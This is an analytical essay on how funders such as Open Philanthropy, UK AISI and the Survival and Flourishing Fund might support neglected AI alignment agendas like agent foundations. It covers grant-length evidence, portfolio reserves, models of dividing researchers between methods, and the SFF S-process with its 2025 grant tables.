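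Of these schemes, the fixed wage is the closest to an ordinary long grant. It seems to have been better for exploration than paying for every success, although the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. It was clearly worse than tolerating early failure and rewarding later success.

The threat of an early end removed most of the benefit of the best scheme. Participants could avoid an early end by following the previous manager's strategy, so the risk was mainly to those who explored. Similarly, a grant review discourages exploration only if ordinary work is a safer way to pass it. The threat also did more damage among participants who disliked risk.

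The payment for people whose game ended early offset some of the loss, but probably less than the table suggests, because the last column leaves out everyone whose game ended after period 10. When Ederer and Manso compared where all participants had ended up by period 10, the payment had no statistically significant effect on finding the best location. The payment did increase exploration in the first ten periods, though this effect was only just significant.

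Participants played for about an hour and earned $24 on average, so the experiment is better evidence about how people respond to incentives than about how they plan a career. In 2025, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and two other institutions registered a new test of the first three pay schemes, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*. They planned to finish in April 2026, but the registry lists the trial as ongoing. Its results could strengthen or weaken the main finding, but not the less certain one about payments after an early end.

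### HHMI investigators and NIH grantees

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) provides the best-known evidence on actual scientists. It compares investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similar scientists who had grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) on very different terms. HHMI is a large American nonprofit that supports biomedical scientists who stay at their own universities, and the NIH is the US government's main funder of medical research.

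| | HHMI | Standard NIH project grant |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Five years | Usually three to five years |
| Purpose | The scientist's research in general | A particular project |
| First review | Lenient | Like any other review |
| Feedback at review | Detailed, from eminent scientists | Some, as part of the renewal decision |
| If the funder does not renew | Support phases out over two years | Support stops |

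The stated lengths aren't far apart, but HHMI's conditions were much more generous, mainly because an investigator could pass the first review with little to show, change projects without permission, and be guaranteed two more years of funding if refused renewal. Azoulay and colleagues saw this as close to the contract in Manso's model, which tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. HHMI has since lengthened its terms to seven years, saying that stable support allows researchers to take more risk.

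HHMI chooses scientists who are already doing very well, so comparing them with the average NIH grantee would be useless. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but not HHMI appointments. They estimated each scientist's likelihood of receiving an appointment from their earlier career, and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators. They then compared how each group's output changed after the time of appointment, which removes any fixed difference in ability between the two groups.

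After appointment, HHMI investigators published about 39 percent more papers than expected based on the comparison group, and about 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. Their research also changed direction more, in ways that suggested they were exploring new topics.

HHMI investigators also had more failures. They published about 35 percent more papers that received fewer citations than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment, adjusting for the papers' ages. Azoulay and colleagues took this as evidence that HHMI had changed how the scientists worked. If HHMI had only been good at spotting future stars, they argued, there would be more hits but no reason to expect more flops.

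That argument helps but isn't conclusive. Flops rose by about as much as total output, so an average HHMI paper was probably no more likely to flop than before. Extra money alone could have produced more papers of every kind, but the near doubling of top papers is harder to explain that way because it is much larger than the rise in output.

HHMI may also have chosen people for qualities that don't show up in a publication record, and weighting the comparison group by past careers can't correct for that. HHMI's reviewers could read proposals, talk to colleagues and judge who had a bold idea ready to pursue. Scientists chosen for boldness would produce more hits, more flops and more changes of direction even if the terms of their grants made no difference.

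Even if HHMI's support caused the whole improvement, the length of the grant may not be the reason. HHMI investigators also got more money, more freedom, better feedback and the prestige of the appointment. The five-year term is the feature that differs least from an NIH grant, so a funder who copied only the term would leave out the larger differences.

### What professors say they would do

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to separate the effects of a grant's size from those of its length by asking researchers about hypothetical grants. They surveyed professors at about 150 major American research universities and got usable answers from 4,175. Only about 3 percent of those they emailed completed the survey. Those who did had publication and grant records similar to those who didn't, and Myers and Tham randomly varied the incentives and reminders to help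 correct for other differences between the two groups.

Each professor imagined receiving a grant of $100,000 to $2 million that lasted two to ten years, with the amount and length set at random. They then picked the two most important changes the grant would let them make from a list of five: take on riskier projects, work faster, move into less related work, expand current projects, or make their results more accurate.

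On average, longer grants did not significantly increase the share who chose riskier projects, but they did reduce the share who chose speed. Myers and Tham estimate that lengthening a grant from three years to five would lower that share by about 3 percentage points, from an average of 36 percent.

Longer grants made tenured professors more likely to choose riskier projects, but not professors without tenure. For the same change from three years to five, the two groups' responses differed by about 5 percentage points. Myers and Tham suggest that a longer grant encourages risk-taking only in people who already have the job security, reputation or resources for it. Professors without tenure may also face a decision about their jobs on a schedule that a longer grant doesn't change.

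Larger grants made professors more likely to expand existing projects and, on weaker evidence, less likely to move in new directions. So a funder who wants new lines of research can't assume that a bigger grant will produce more of them.

The survey recorded professors' stated priorities, not what they did. Professors had to choose exactly two changes, so it measures which goals gain importance relative to the others. Tenure was also not randomly assigned, so something else about tenured professors could explain the difference. Still, the survey agrees with the HHMI study where the two overlap, since most HHMI investigators had secure posts or were on their way to them.

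In another exercise, Myers and Tham offered each professor a shorter grant and asked how little money a longer one could provide before they stopped preferring it. The shorter grants averaged $782,000 over 3.5 years. The longer ones averaged eight years, and professors considered them equally good at about $607,000 on average. Myers and Tham's main estimate is that professors would give up about $57,000 for each extra year, or 7 percent of the average grant. Excluding the tenth of respondents most willing to give up money lowers the estimate to about $34,000.

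Professors therefore seem to care much more about money than time, but an extra year in this exercise only gave them longer to spend the same total. When alignment researchers ask for three years of support instead of one, they usually mean three years of salary, and the survey didn't measure how much professors value that.

Myers and Tham concluded that grant terms probably affect who applies more than how recipients work. Changing a grant's size or length by 15 to 30 percent, the range funders usually consider, moved the share of professors choosing any given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

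### How much carries over to alignment

Researchers on neglected alignment agendas often have no university post. If an HHMI investigator's risky project failed, HHMI kept paying for two more years and the university still employed them. An independent researcher who spends a three-year grant on a failed theory may have neither a salary nor a record that other employers value. In this respect, professors without tenure are a better comparison than HHMI investigators, and longer grants didn't make those professors more willing to take risks.

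How far that result applies to independent researchers depends on why the professors without tenure were cautious. If they were cautious because a tenure committee would judge them soon however long their grants were, the result may not apply, since independent researchers have no such committee. Their funder may be the only judge that matters, so a longer grant would postpone the judgment. If the professors were cautious because they had nothing to fall back on, independent researchers have the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree. Myers and Tham's survey doesn't show which explanation is right, but a funder can avoid the question by offering both a longer grant and some security after it ends.

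Most people on neglected agendas have also already taken their main risk. The studies are about whether better grant terms would lead someone doing ordinary work to try something new. A researcher who has spent years on agent foundations doesn't need that encouragement, and in Manso's terms may find conventional work less attractive. For them, a longer grant mainly affects whether they can afford to stay. It may also affect whether newcomers join, which fits Myers and Tham's conclusion that grant terms matter most for who applies.

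HHMI investigators were also more likely to change direction, which is good for a funder who wants discoveries in biology generally. That freedom is a drawback when the goal is to sustain one neglected agenda, because researchers may leave it. Open Philanthropy's general support for MIRI has the same drawback.

Manso's reward for late success is harder to reproduce in alignment. In his model, everyone can tell a success from a failure at the end of each period. Biomedical funders can use citations as an imperfect measure of success. But a funder backing a theory of agency may be no better able to judge the work in year five than in year one. The grant then tolerates failure but doesn't dependably reward success, much like the fixed wage in the lemonade experiment. A funder can reduce this problem by agreeing with the researcher at the start on what would count as progress by the end of the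 grant and who will judge it.

Long grants look more valuable for alignment researchers than for professors, because an independent researcher may depend on one grant for both salary and research costs. The professors in the survey earned about $157,000 a year on average, and only about $25,000 of that depended on grants or similar temporary money. They also had an average of $431,000 in research funding already guaranteed for the next five years. Myers and Tham found that people who disliked risk, or had trouble raising money elsewhere, were willing to give up more money for a longer grant. The same was true of people whose research needed less capital, such as most mathematicians.

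A small, long grant would suit such a person, but science funders rarely make them. Of the roughly 222,000 university grants that Myers and Tham examined, fewer than 1.5 percent lasted more than six years and were worth less than $1 million. Because there are so few of these grants, past experience provides little evidence about them.

The case for patience is weaker if advanced AI may arrive soon. In the earlier example, exploring produced 0.1 fewer successes in the first period and 0.12 more in the second. If there is a 20 percent chance that advanced AI arrives between the two periods and makes further work pointless, the expected gain falls to 0.096, which is less than the 0.1 lost. With five periods and the same risk before each new one, the expected gain is about 0.28, so exploring is still clearly better. Whether exploring is worthwhile therefore depends on how long the research takes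 to show promise compared with the time left.

Promising a generous renewal also won't do much to change what a researcher works on now if they doubt there will be a year five.

But the example assumes that the conventional method works half the time. Some supporters of neglected agendas think current methods have almost no chance of aligning systems much more capable than their overseers. If they are right, a funder gives up very little by exploring, even when time is short. A funder who thinks empirical work on today's models is making real progress gives up much more, and should want stronger evidence before paying for years of theory.

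## Setting aside part of a portfolio for neglected agendas

A funder that thinks empirical work is going well can still put some of its money into theory. For example, it can reserve a tenth of its budget for agendas it mostly doubts, and compare those proposals only with one another. The more common approach is to score every proposal separately and fund the best ones until the money runs out.

A funder that scores each proposal separately can leave an agenda with nothing, even when it thinks the agenda deserves some money. Suppose a funder has $10 million and receives ten $1 million proposals for agenda A and ten for agenda B. It weights each agenda by the chance that it is right and how much it would help, giving A 0.8 and B 0.2. Every A proposal then outscores every B proposal, so A gets all the money. But the tenth grant to A probably achieves less than the first, because the best people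 and the most obvious projects get funded early, and the scores don't reflect this.

The funder could correct the problem by rescoring the remaining proposals after each grant. SFF does something similar when it asks evaluators how much each additional dollar to an applicant is worth. A funder whose staff score proposals in isolation needs a cruder method, such as deciding how to divide the portfolio before scoring.

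### How returns determine the split

The funder does the most good by splitting the money so that the last dollar given to each agenda does the same amount of good. If returns grow with the square root of funding, the funder wants to maximize 0.8√a + 0.2√b, where a and b are the amounts going to A and B. The last dollars do equal good when √a is four times √b, so A should get 16 times as much as B, or about $9.4 million to $0.6 million. If returns grow with the logarithm of funding, A should get only four times as much as B, or $8 million to $2 million.

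The plain logarithm makes the first dollar infinitely valuable, so every agenda gets something, however bad it is. Adding $1 million to each amount before taking the logarithm fixes this, so a sufficiently weak agenda gets nothing.

| How returns grow | B's amount if its weight is 0.2 | B's amount if its weight is 0.05 | B's amount if its weight is 0.2 and others already spend $40M on A |
|---|---|---|---|
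| In proportion to money | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Square root of money | $0.59M | $0.03M | $2.9M |
| Logarithm of money | $2.0M | $0.5M | $10M |
| Logarithm of money plus $1M | $1.4M | $0 | $9.4M |

The case for a reserve therefore depends on how fast returns diminish. It also depends heavily on the weights, and sensible people could easily disagree about whether an obscure agenda deserves a weight of 0.2 or 0.05. With square-root returns, that disagreement changes the amount B gets by a factor of about 20.

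The reserve adds little when nobody else is funding either agenda. With square-root returns, the best split does only about 3 percent more good than giving everything to A. The gain is much larger when others have already put $40 million into A. With square-root returns, the best split of the funder's $10 million then does about 30 percent more good than giving it all to A. Under the assumptions in the last row, it does 2.7 times as much good.

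That last column is the closest to alignment, where AI companies and most philanthropists already pay for empirical work. A funder should therefore set its shares based on what the whole field spends. A small funder might reasonably put most of its money into neglected agendas even if it thinks they are less promising than mainstream ones.

### Dividing researchers between methods

Philosophers of science have studied the same problem with researchers instead of dollars. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, which everyone agrees is more promising, or they can guess and build models. If each chemist picks the more promising method, nobody builds models, and the community won't find the structure in cases where only model-building would have worked.

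In the simpler version of Kitcher's model, a method with n people working on it succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly it responds to more people. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed. With N people in total, the best number to put on the better method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

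A community of N people should divide its work between two methods whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. Suppose the better method has at most a 60 percent chance of success, the other has at most 15 percent, and k is 0.1. A community of 10 should put everyone on the better method, a community of 20 should put three people on the other one, and a community of 100 should put 43 there. With 100 people, dividing the work raises the chance of success from about 60 to about 75 percent, because the better method gains almost nothing from the extra people.

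This suggests that the case for neglected agendas gets stronger as a field grows, but it doesn't show that alignment currently has the wrong split. The 2025 survey of AI safety organizations counted 122 people in interpretability groups and eight in agent foundations groups. If 100 people are enough to realize 63 percent of either agenda's potential (k = 0.01), Kitcher's formula implies that this split is right when interpretability is about three times as promising as agent foundations. Plenty of people would accept that ratio. If 20 people are enough, interpretability would have to be about 300 times as promising, which is much harder to defend. So the argument depends on how many people can usefully work on an agenda, and there is little evidence about that.

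Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass of people, where the chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again until the method has all the people it can use. A method with a quarter of those people has about 16 percent of its maximum chance of success, and one with a tenth has less than 3 percent. If theoretical agendas work like this, a token reserve is the worst choice, because it costs money and achieves almost nothing. The funder should either pay for a team large enough to make progress or leave the agenda to someone else.

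### Would researchers spread out anyway?

A reserve would be unnecessary if researchers divided themselves sensibly among methods, and Kitcher showed how ambition might lead them to do so. Suppose chemists can use either of two methods to find a molecule's structure. Whoever finds it wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning. As one method becomes crowded, it becomes less attractive, and some chemists switch to the other. If each method's chance of success rises quickly as chemists join, they settle roughly in proportion to the methods' prospects, so a method a quarter as promising as its rival attracts about a fifth of the chemists.

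When a method needs a critical mass of researchers, one researcher who switches to it may achieve too little to make the move worthwhile. Kitcher's remedy was for several people to switch together, as when the head of a laboratory changes direction and the graduate students follow. A funder can do the same by paying for a whole team.

His result relies on everyone knowing what everyone else is doing and how promising each method is. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, relaxed both assumptions in computer simulations. They gave 500 simulated scientists a choice between an easier project and a harder one, and rewarded each scientist for raising a project's chance of success. With full information, the scientists divided themselves well between the two. When each could see only those within half the maximum distance, most chose the easier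 project. When that range fell below about 30 percent of the maximum, nobody chose the harder one. Scientists who see only a few colleagues underestimate how crowded the easier project is, so they overestimate what they would add to it.

Disagreement about the projects' difficulty put fewer scientists on the wrong project, between 1 and 7 percent in the main comparison and up to nearly 12 percent when the projects differed more in difficulty. These errors favored the easier project in a population of 500, but with only 50 scientists, about 17 percent wrongly chose the harder one, so a small field can also have too many people on its hardest problems.

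Kitcher's prize, like Manso's reward for late success, requires a success that everyone can recognize. Alignment researchers mostly respond to salaries and grants instead. *Some Remarks on the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015) argues that institutions can determine how researchers divide themselves between methods, as can something like an invisible hand.

A large funder is well placed to correct one of the errors in the simulations, because it can find out how many people work on each agenda. But it has no special knowledge of which agendas will succeed. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that new research projects even have objective chances of success, and treat the probabilities as bets that scientists are willing to make. A funder dividing its money among agendas has to make the same kind of bet.

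### What Open Philanthropy asked for in 2025

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited applications in 21 areas of technical AI safety. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest.

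Open Philanthropy starred eight areas it was especially eager to fund, marked three others with a dagger to show that proposals would face a high bar, and left ten unmarked. It didn't reserve a share of the money for any area. The marks raised or lowered the standard a proposal had to meet, so an area's total depended on who applied and how staff judged the proposals.

| Area | Mark | What it meant for theoretical work |
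|---|---|---|
| Estimating the probability of rare misbehavior from a model's internals | Star | A favorite for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds |
| Theory of inductive biases (what training tends to make a network learn) | None | Included singular learning theory; had to apply to real networks |
| Conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI | Dagger | Included research on the nature of agency |
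| New moonshots for aligning superintelligence | Dagger | Entirely new agendas, with a case that their central problems are tractable |

Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to consider theoretical work. Someone with a mathematical background could apply in a starred area, and developmental interpretability fitted easily under inductive biases. Agent foundations was much less favored. In its guide to the areas, Open Philanthropy (2025) wrote only that it "may also be interested" in foundational research on agency and intelligence. It wanted applicants with a strong record on philosophically difficult problems, and preferred projects with some connection to experiments.

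Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the high bar. It thought that conceptual work, including work on agency, had historically "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and it said it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. Doubts about tractability are a reason to give the area a low weight. A reserve wouldn't make up for the staff's lack of expertise unless somebody else judged the proposals, so a funder in that position could bring in outside evaluators or give a budget to someone who knows the area.

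Open Philanthropy wrote that its list of 21 areas leaned toward those its evaluators knew, and that it didn't claim to have picked the most important ones. It would fund some work outside the list but give priority to work within it.

The high bar Open Philanthropy set for entirely new agendas aimed at superintelligence also seems at odds with its own account of the problem. It was far from confident that any existing technique would keep working on AI systems much more capable than people, and it wrote that solving this seemed to require fundamental research toward a more principled theory of how AI systems behave. The two positions are partly compatible, since Open Philanthropy hoped to get some of that theory from the more practical areas in the table. It also offered planning grants of three to six months to people with moonshot ideas, so that they could develop a proposal, consult advisors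 and look for partners. These grants are a cheap way to investigate a strange idea, but the applicant then needs a much larger grant within months.

The technical team gave far more in 2025 than the $40 million it had planned for the call, but its total doesn't show how much went to the daggered areas. The clearest sign of support for agent foundations came later and separately, when Coefficient Giving funded Resolution. Resolution's leaders decide how much of that money goes to their agent foundations team, so a funder can support a neglected agenda this way without assessing it directly.

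### Broad calls and separate rounds

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project with money from governments, companies and philanthropists. The project started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners later brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The philanthropic partners include Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

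AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final assessment. Sixty projects received funding, which was about one in 13 of all applications and more than half of the shortlist.

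AISI got a varied portfolio by inviting applications broadly, and doesn't describe setting aside fixed shares of it. The winners work in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. One group is applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Another is developing a training method whose results should be easier for researchers to predict.

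However, funding a wide range of disciplines isn't the same as supporting neglected agendas. The three projects that AISI chose to describe involve Yoshua Bengio's organization LawZero and professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford. These people could raise money elsewhere. They may bring new ideas into alignment at little risk to their careers, which is valuable, but funding them doesn't help a mathematician who has already left academia to work on agent foundations.

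The 2026 theme rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) are a much purer example of deciding shares first. SFF planned to spend $2–4 million each on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment, which together make up 30 percent of its planned giving for the year. Each round has its own evaluators with relevant experience, and its applicants compete only with one another. SFF said it wanted to reach work that might not have found support in earlier rounds.

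These rounds spread SFF's giving across causes, but none is for a neglected approach to alignment. SFF does connect the themes to AI, describing human enhancement, for instance, as another way for people to keep pace with AI systems. But a researcher in agent foundations has to apply through the main round, which includes the Freedom and Fairness tracks, and compete with very different kinds of work.

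SFF could use the same design for alignment theory, with a fixed budget and evaluators who understand the mathematics. Even a $2 million round would exceed the roughly $1.67 million that SFF recommended in 2025 for agent foundations and closely related research. SFF expects to announce the results of its theme rounds by the end of November 2026, so it is too early to say whether separate rounds find good projects that the main round would have missed.

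### Is the neglect deserved?

An agenda may have little money because the people who looked at it closely were unimpressed. Agent foundations, for example, received lukewarm reviews in 2016, and MIRI itself later lost confidence in it. A reserve could keep such an agenda funded despite evidence that should count against it.

This objection is right that neglect alone doesn't justify a grant. The calculations above already account for the agenda's quality through its weight. In the last row of the table, with no other funders, B gets nothing once its weight falls below about 0.083. A funder should give nothing to a neglected agenda it thinks is hopeless, but a reserve that has to be spent every year would force it to fund the agenda anyway.

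The harder cases are agendas that look weak but not hopeless. Kitcher discusses two such cases from the history of science. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that nothing could move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory of continental drift, which turned out to be right. Joseph Priestley kept defending the phlogiston theory of combustion long after most chemists had abandoned it, and he was wrong. Kitcher thinks both communities were better off with a stubborn minority. Because both minorities were small, his examples support keeping a few capable people on an unpopular theory, but not dividing the field's money evenly.

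Neglect would be weaker evidence of poor quality if reviewers tended to mark down unusual ideas. Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, using a real competition for medical research grants. They randomly assigned 150 proposals to 142 expert reviewers, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. In an earlier version of the study, the penalty was about 4.5 percentile points per standard deviation of novelty.

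That penalty could decide a close case, especially where only one applicant in 13 succeeds, but it is far too small to explain why an entire agenda has almost no money. Reviewers in the same experiment gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. If alignment researchers do the same, having experts on a neglected agenda review its proposals wouldn't necessarily raise the scores.

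By contrast, *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng, Blasco and colleagues, 2022) found that among submissions to 49 biology and physics journals, papers in the most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than those in the least novel fifth. The two results may be compatible, because editors judge finished work while funders judge plans.

Both studies count work as novel when it combines ideas that researchers rarely combine. They don't measure neglect, and an agenda can be neglected without being new. Agent foundations, for example, has existed for more than a decade, and many grantmakers have already formed an opinion of it. A bias against novelty is more relevant to people proposing an unfamiliar agenda.

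### Missing applications

Funders also say they would support more unusual work if good applicants appeared. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, lukeprog (2025) wrote that large gaps remained mainly because Coefficient Giving and other funders didn't receive promising applications for most of the things they wanted done. Peter Favaloro, a technical grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, had earlier written that limited staff held back its grants. But he added that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund.

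If this is right, a reserve would go unspent or fund weak projects. But the first statement was about gaps that Coefficient Giving had already identified, such as policy work in neglected countries and software to protect AI models from theft. It is weak evidence about agendas the funder hadn't asked for.

Published priorities also affect who applies. In 2025, Open Philanthropy encouraged anyone considering more than one area to avoid those marked with a dagger. A researcher who could work on either agency or control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would stop an AI system that was trying to evade them, had good reason to propose control evaluations. Students choosing what to study can read the same list. A shortage of good applications on agency a year later would partly reflect that advice, and the funder couldn't tell how much.

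The Alignment Project's broad call attracted many applicants from outside the usual organizations, but only about an eighth of the applications made the shortlist, which gives the funders' complaint some support. Coefficient Giving reported substantial interest from researchers after its 2025 call closed, and said in a job advertisement that it wanted more staff to reopen the call and keep it open longer. Its technical team had only three grantmakers at the time. Many researchers can want funding even when few have a proposal that a busy grantmaker can approve quickly.

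Hiring may influence the portfolio as much as any published list. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, a recruitment post by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, says that the job isn't mainly sorting through proposals, and that a new hire who wants to prioritize a particular kind of work has a good chance of making a lot of it happen. A single grantmaker who understood learning theory might therefore do more for that agenda than a reserve that nobody on the staff knew how to spend.

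A funder could find out whether applicants exist for theoretical agendas by announcing a fixed sum for them, naming evaluators who know the subject, and promising to return any money the evaluators don't want to spend to the main budget. Open Philanthropy described its 2025 call as partly an experiment to learn about demand for funding, but it couldn't learn much about demand in areas it was advising people to avoid.

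## How SFF lets a minority of evaluators fund an agenda

If a funder averages its evaluators' scores, an applicant needs at least moderate support from most of them, which a neglected agenda rarely has. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) instead gives each evaluator, or recommender, something close to a separate budget. It calls its procedure the S-process, where the S stands for "simulation", because the funder and the recommenders use software to see how a change of opinion would change the grants.

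### From opinions to grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's “S-process” for making grant recommendations* credits the procedure to Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka. The oldest round listed in the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, from late 2019, distributed about $2 million. SFF expected to distribute $34.9 million from the 2025 round. Zvi (2026), a blogger and four-time recommender, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the core of the process hasn't changed since 2021, apart from a new screening stage.

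Recommenders draw a curve for each applicant instead of proposing a grant size. The curve, called a marginal utility function, shows how much good they think each additional dollar would do. In 2021 they drew it by setting the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the value fell in between.

Suppose a recommender values the first dollar to group A at 10 and thinks the value falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. For group B, the value starts at 6 and falls in a straight line to zero at $300,000. If this recommender controls $150,000, the software starts by giving money only to A. After $80,000, another dollar to A is worth 6, the same as the first dollar to B, so both groups receive money from then on. When the budget runs out, A has $100,000, B has $50,000, and the next dollar to either would be worth 5.

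The software compares a recommender's values only with each other, so someone who multiplied every number by ten would produce the same grants.

The funder, Jaan Tallinn, draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values each additional dollar a given person directs. The software then simulates the round, with recommenders taking turns giving a small sum ($1,000 in 2021) to whichever applicant they think would use it best, given what that applicant already has. Everyone can see the likely grants, argue about them and revise their curves. In 2025 Tallinn could also adjust the amounts at the end, and he always decides whether to make a grant.

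### One enthusiast and five skeptics

In a simple example, six recommenders control $100,000 each. A theory group needs $100,000, and two large laboratories could use $300,000 each. One recommender values every dollar given to the theory group at 10, and the other five value those dollars at zero. All six value every dollar given to either laboratory at 6.

With averaged scores, the theory group scores 1.7 and the laboratories score 6, so the laboratories receive the whole $600,000. In the S-process, the enthusiast gives $100,000 to the theory group, and the other five evaluators divide $500,000 between the laboratories. The theory group gets all the money it needs, and each laboratory receives $50,000 less than it would with averaging.

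The S-process can also fail in the opposite way. Suppose each of the six recommenders has a different favorite applicant, which could use that recommender's whole budget. Each recommender values their favorite at 10 per dollar and the other favorites at nothing, but all six value a seventh applicant at 9. Each recommender then funds only their favorite, so the seventh applicant gets nothing, although it would easily win on averaged scores.

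In 2025, SFF used a partial remedy called the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated participant whose curves are the average of the real recommenders' curves, weighted to give each recommender equal influence. It directed $3.58 million, about 10 percent of the round.

The enthusiast in the first example could fund the theory group even if the other five thought its work was harmful. The other five could argue against the grant and publicly disendorse it once SFF announced it. SFF marked two of its 2025 recommendations as controversial because of such disendorsements. It still recommended $667,000 for one of them, Ovelle Bio, although at least two recommenders had disendorsed it. Funding work over these objections is less worrying for mathematical theory, where the most likely harm is wasted money, than for work that might speed up dangerous technology.

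Recommenders who expect a colleague to fund an applicant they both like also have a reason to lower their own curve for that applicant and spend the money elsewhere. Zvi thinks people can game the process a little, but only in obvious ways, and says that SFF's recommenders are unusually good at cooperating.

### The 2025 round as a test

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had six recommenders on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track and three on the Fairness Track. The Freedom Track sought work on protecting liberty from concentrated power, and the Fairness Track sought work on sharing AI's benefits and control more widely. Recommenders on any track could fund any eligible applicant. The fund published how much each track and the simulated recommender contributed to each recommendation, so readers can roughly compare individual enthusiasm with average opinion.

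| Organization (thousands of dollars) | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| PIBBSS | 12 | 1,002 | 0 | 0 | 1,014 |
| Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group | 17 | 689 | 0 | 0 | 706 |
| Timaeus | 80 | 195 | 0 | 1 | 276 |
| FAR AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 | 756 |

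MIRI received 97 percent of its recommendation from the Freedom Track and nothing from the simulated recommender. The same pattern holds for the Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group and for PIBBSS (now Principles of Intelligence), which brings ideas from fields such as biology and social science into alignment. FAR AI, an AI safety research organization, instead received nearly three quarters of its money from the simulated recommender. Like the seventh applicant in the example, it seems to have had many supporters who preferred to spend their own budgets on something else.

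Agent foundations and closely related research did not follow MIRI's pattern.

| Recipient (thousands of dollars) | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | 251 | 195 | 0 | 147 | 593 |
| John Wentworth | 108 | 120 | 0 | 30 | 258 |
| David Lorell | 80 | 110 | 0 | 40 | 230 |
| James Payor | 105 | 34 | 0 | 63 | 202 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network, technical research | 43 | 97 | 0 | 25 | 165 |
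| CORAL | 47 | 71 | 0 | 22 | 140 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network, algorithm design | 0 | 64 | 0 | 15 | 79 |
| All seven | 634 | 691 | 0 | 342 | 1,667 |

These seven grants received 9.6 percent of the money allocated by the simulated recommender, which represents average opinion. That is about twice their share of the money directed by recommenders in the Main Track (4.2 percent) and the Freedom Track (4.9 percent). Six of the seven also received money from both the Main and Freedom tracks, so each of those six had at least two supporters.

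Support for agent foundations therefore wasn't limited to a minority of this panel, even though few people work on it. It helped that the grants were small, because an average recommender may well value an applicant's first $50,000 highly and its next million much less. The S-process may still have increased these grants, since four fifths of the money came from the tracks. But the best evidence that a minority can get an applicant funded comes from larger organizations with broader programs, and the largest of them, MIRI, was doing only a small amount of technical research by then.

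### What the table can't show

A track pools several people, so the Freedom Track's $1,561,000 for MIRI could have come from one recommender or from all three.

The tracks also had very different budgets. SFF had planned to spend $2–4 million through the Freedom Track, but its three recommenders directed $13.99 million, an average of $4.7 million each, compared with about $2.5 million each on the Main Track and $600,000 on the Fairness Track. A lone enthusiast on the Fairness Track could therefore have directed much less money to an agenda than one on the Freedom Track. How much a minority can fund through the S-process depends on how far Tallinn chooses to defer to the people in it.

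The table shows only who funded each applicant, not who else would have, so a zero from the simulated recommender doesn't mean that the average recommender thought the applicant worthless. Suppose the average curve for MIRI reached zero at $1 million. Once the Freedom Track had brought MIRI's funding past that amount, the simulated recommender would add nothing, although it might have given several hundred thousand dollars if the Freedom Track had given nothing.

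Two of the six Main Track recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were MIRI leaders. In 2021, SFF didn't let recommenders fund organizations with which they had a conflict of interest. If that rule still applied in 2025, two likely supporters couldn't contribute to MIRI's total, and their absence may also have lowered the average.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund simulated how it would have distributed a budget $15 million larger. MIRI would have received only $160,000 more, while METR, which measures what AI systems can do, would have received another $1.21 million. Apparently, MIRI's supporters had already given it nearly all the money they thought it could use well, while METR had not reached that point.

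### Who sits on the panel

Who sits on the panel probably matters more to a neglected agenda than the formula that combines the panelists' opinions. Suppose one in ten of the people SFF might invite would champion a given agenda, and SFF picks its panel at random. A panel of six then has a 47 percent chance of including a champion, and a panel of twelve has a 72 percent chance. Changing the panel every round also creates renewal risk for an agenda with few supporters. If the agenda needs money from three rounds in a row, each with a new panel of twelve, the chance that all three panels include a champion is 37 percent.

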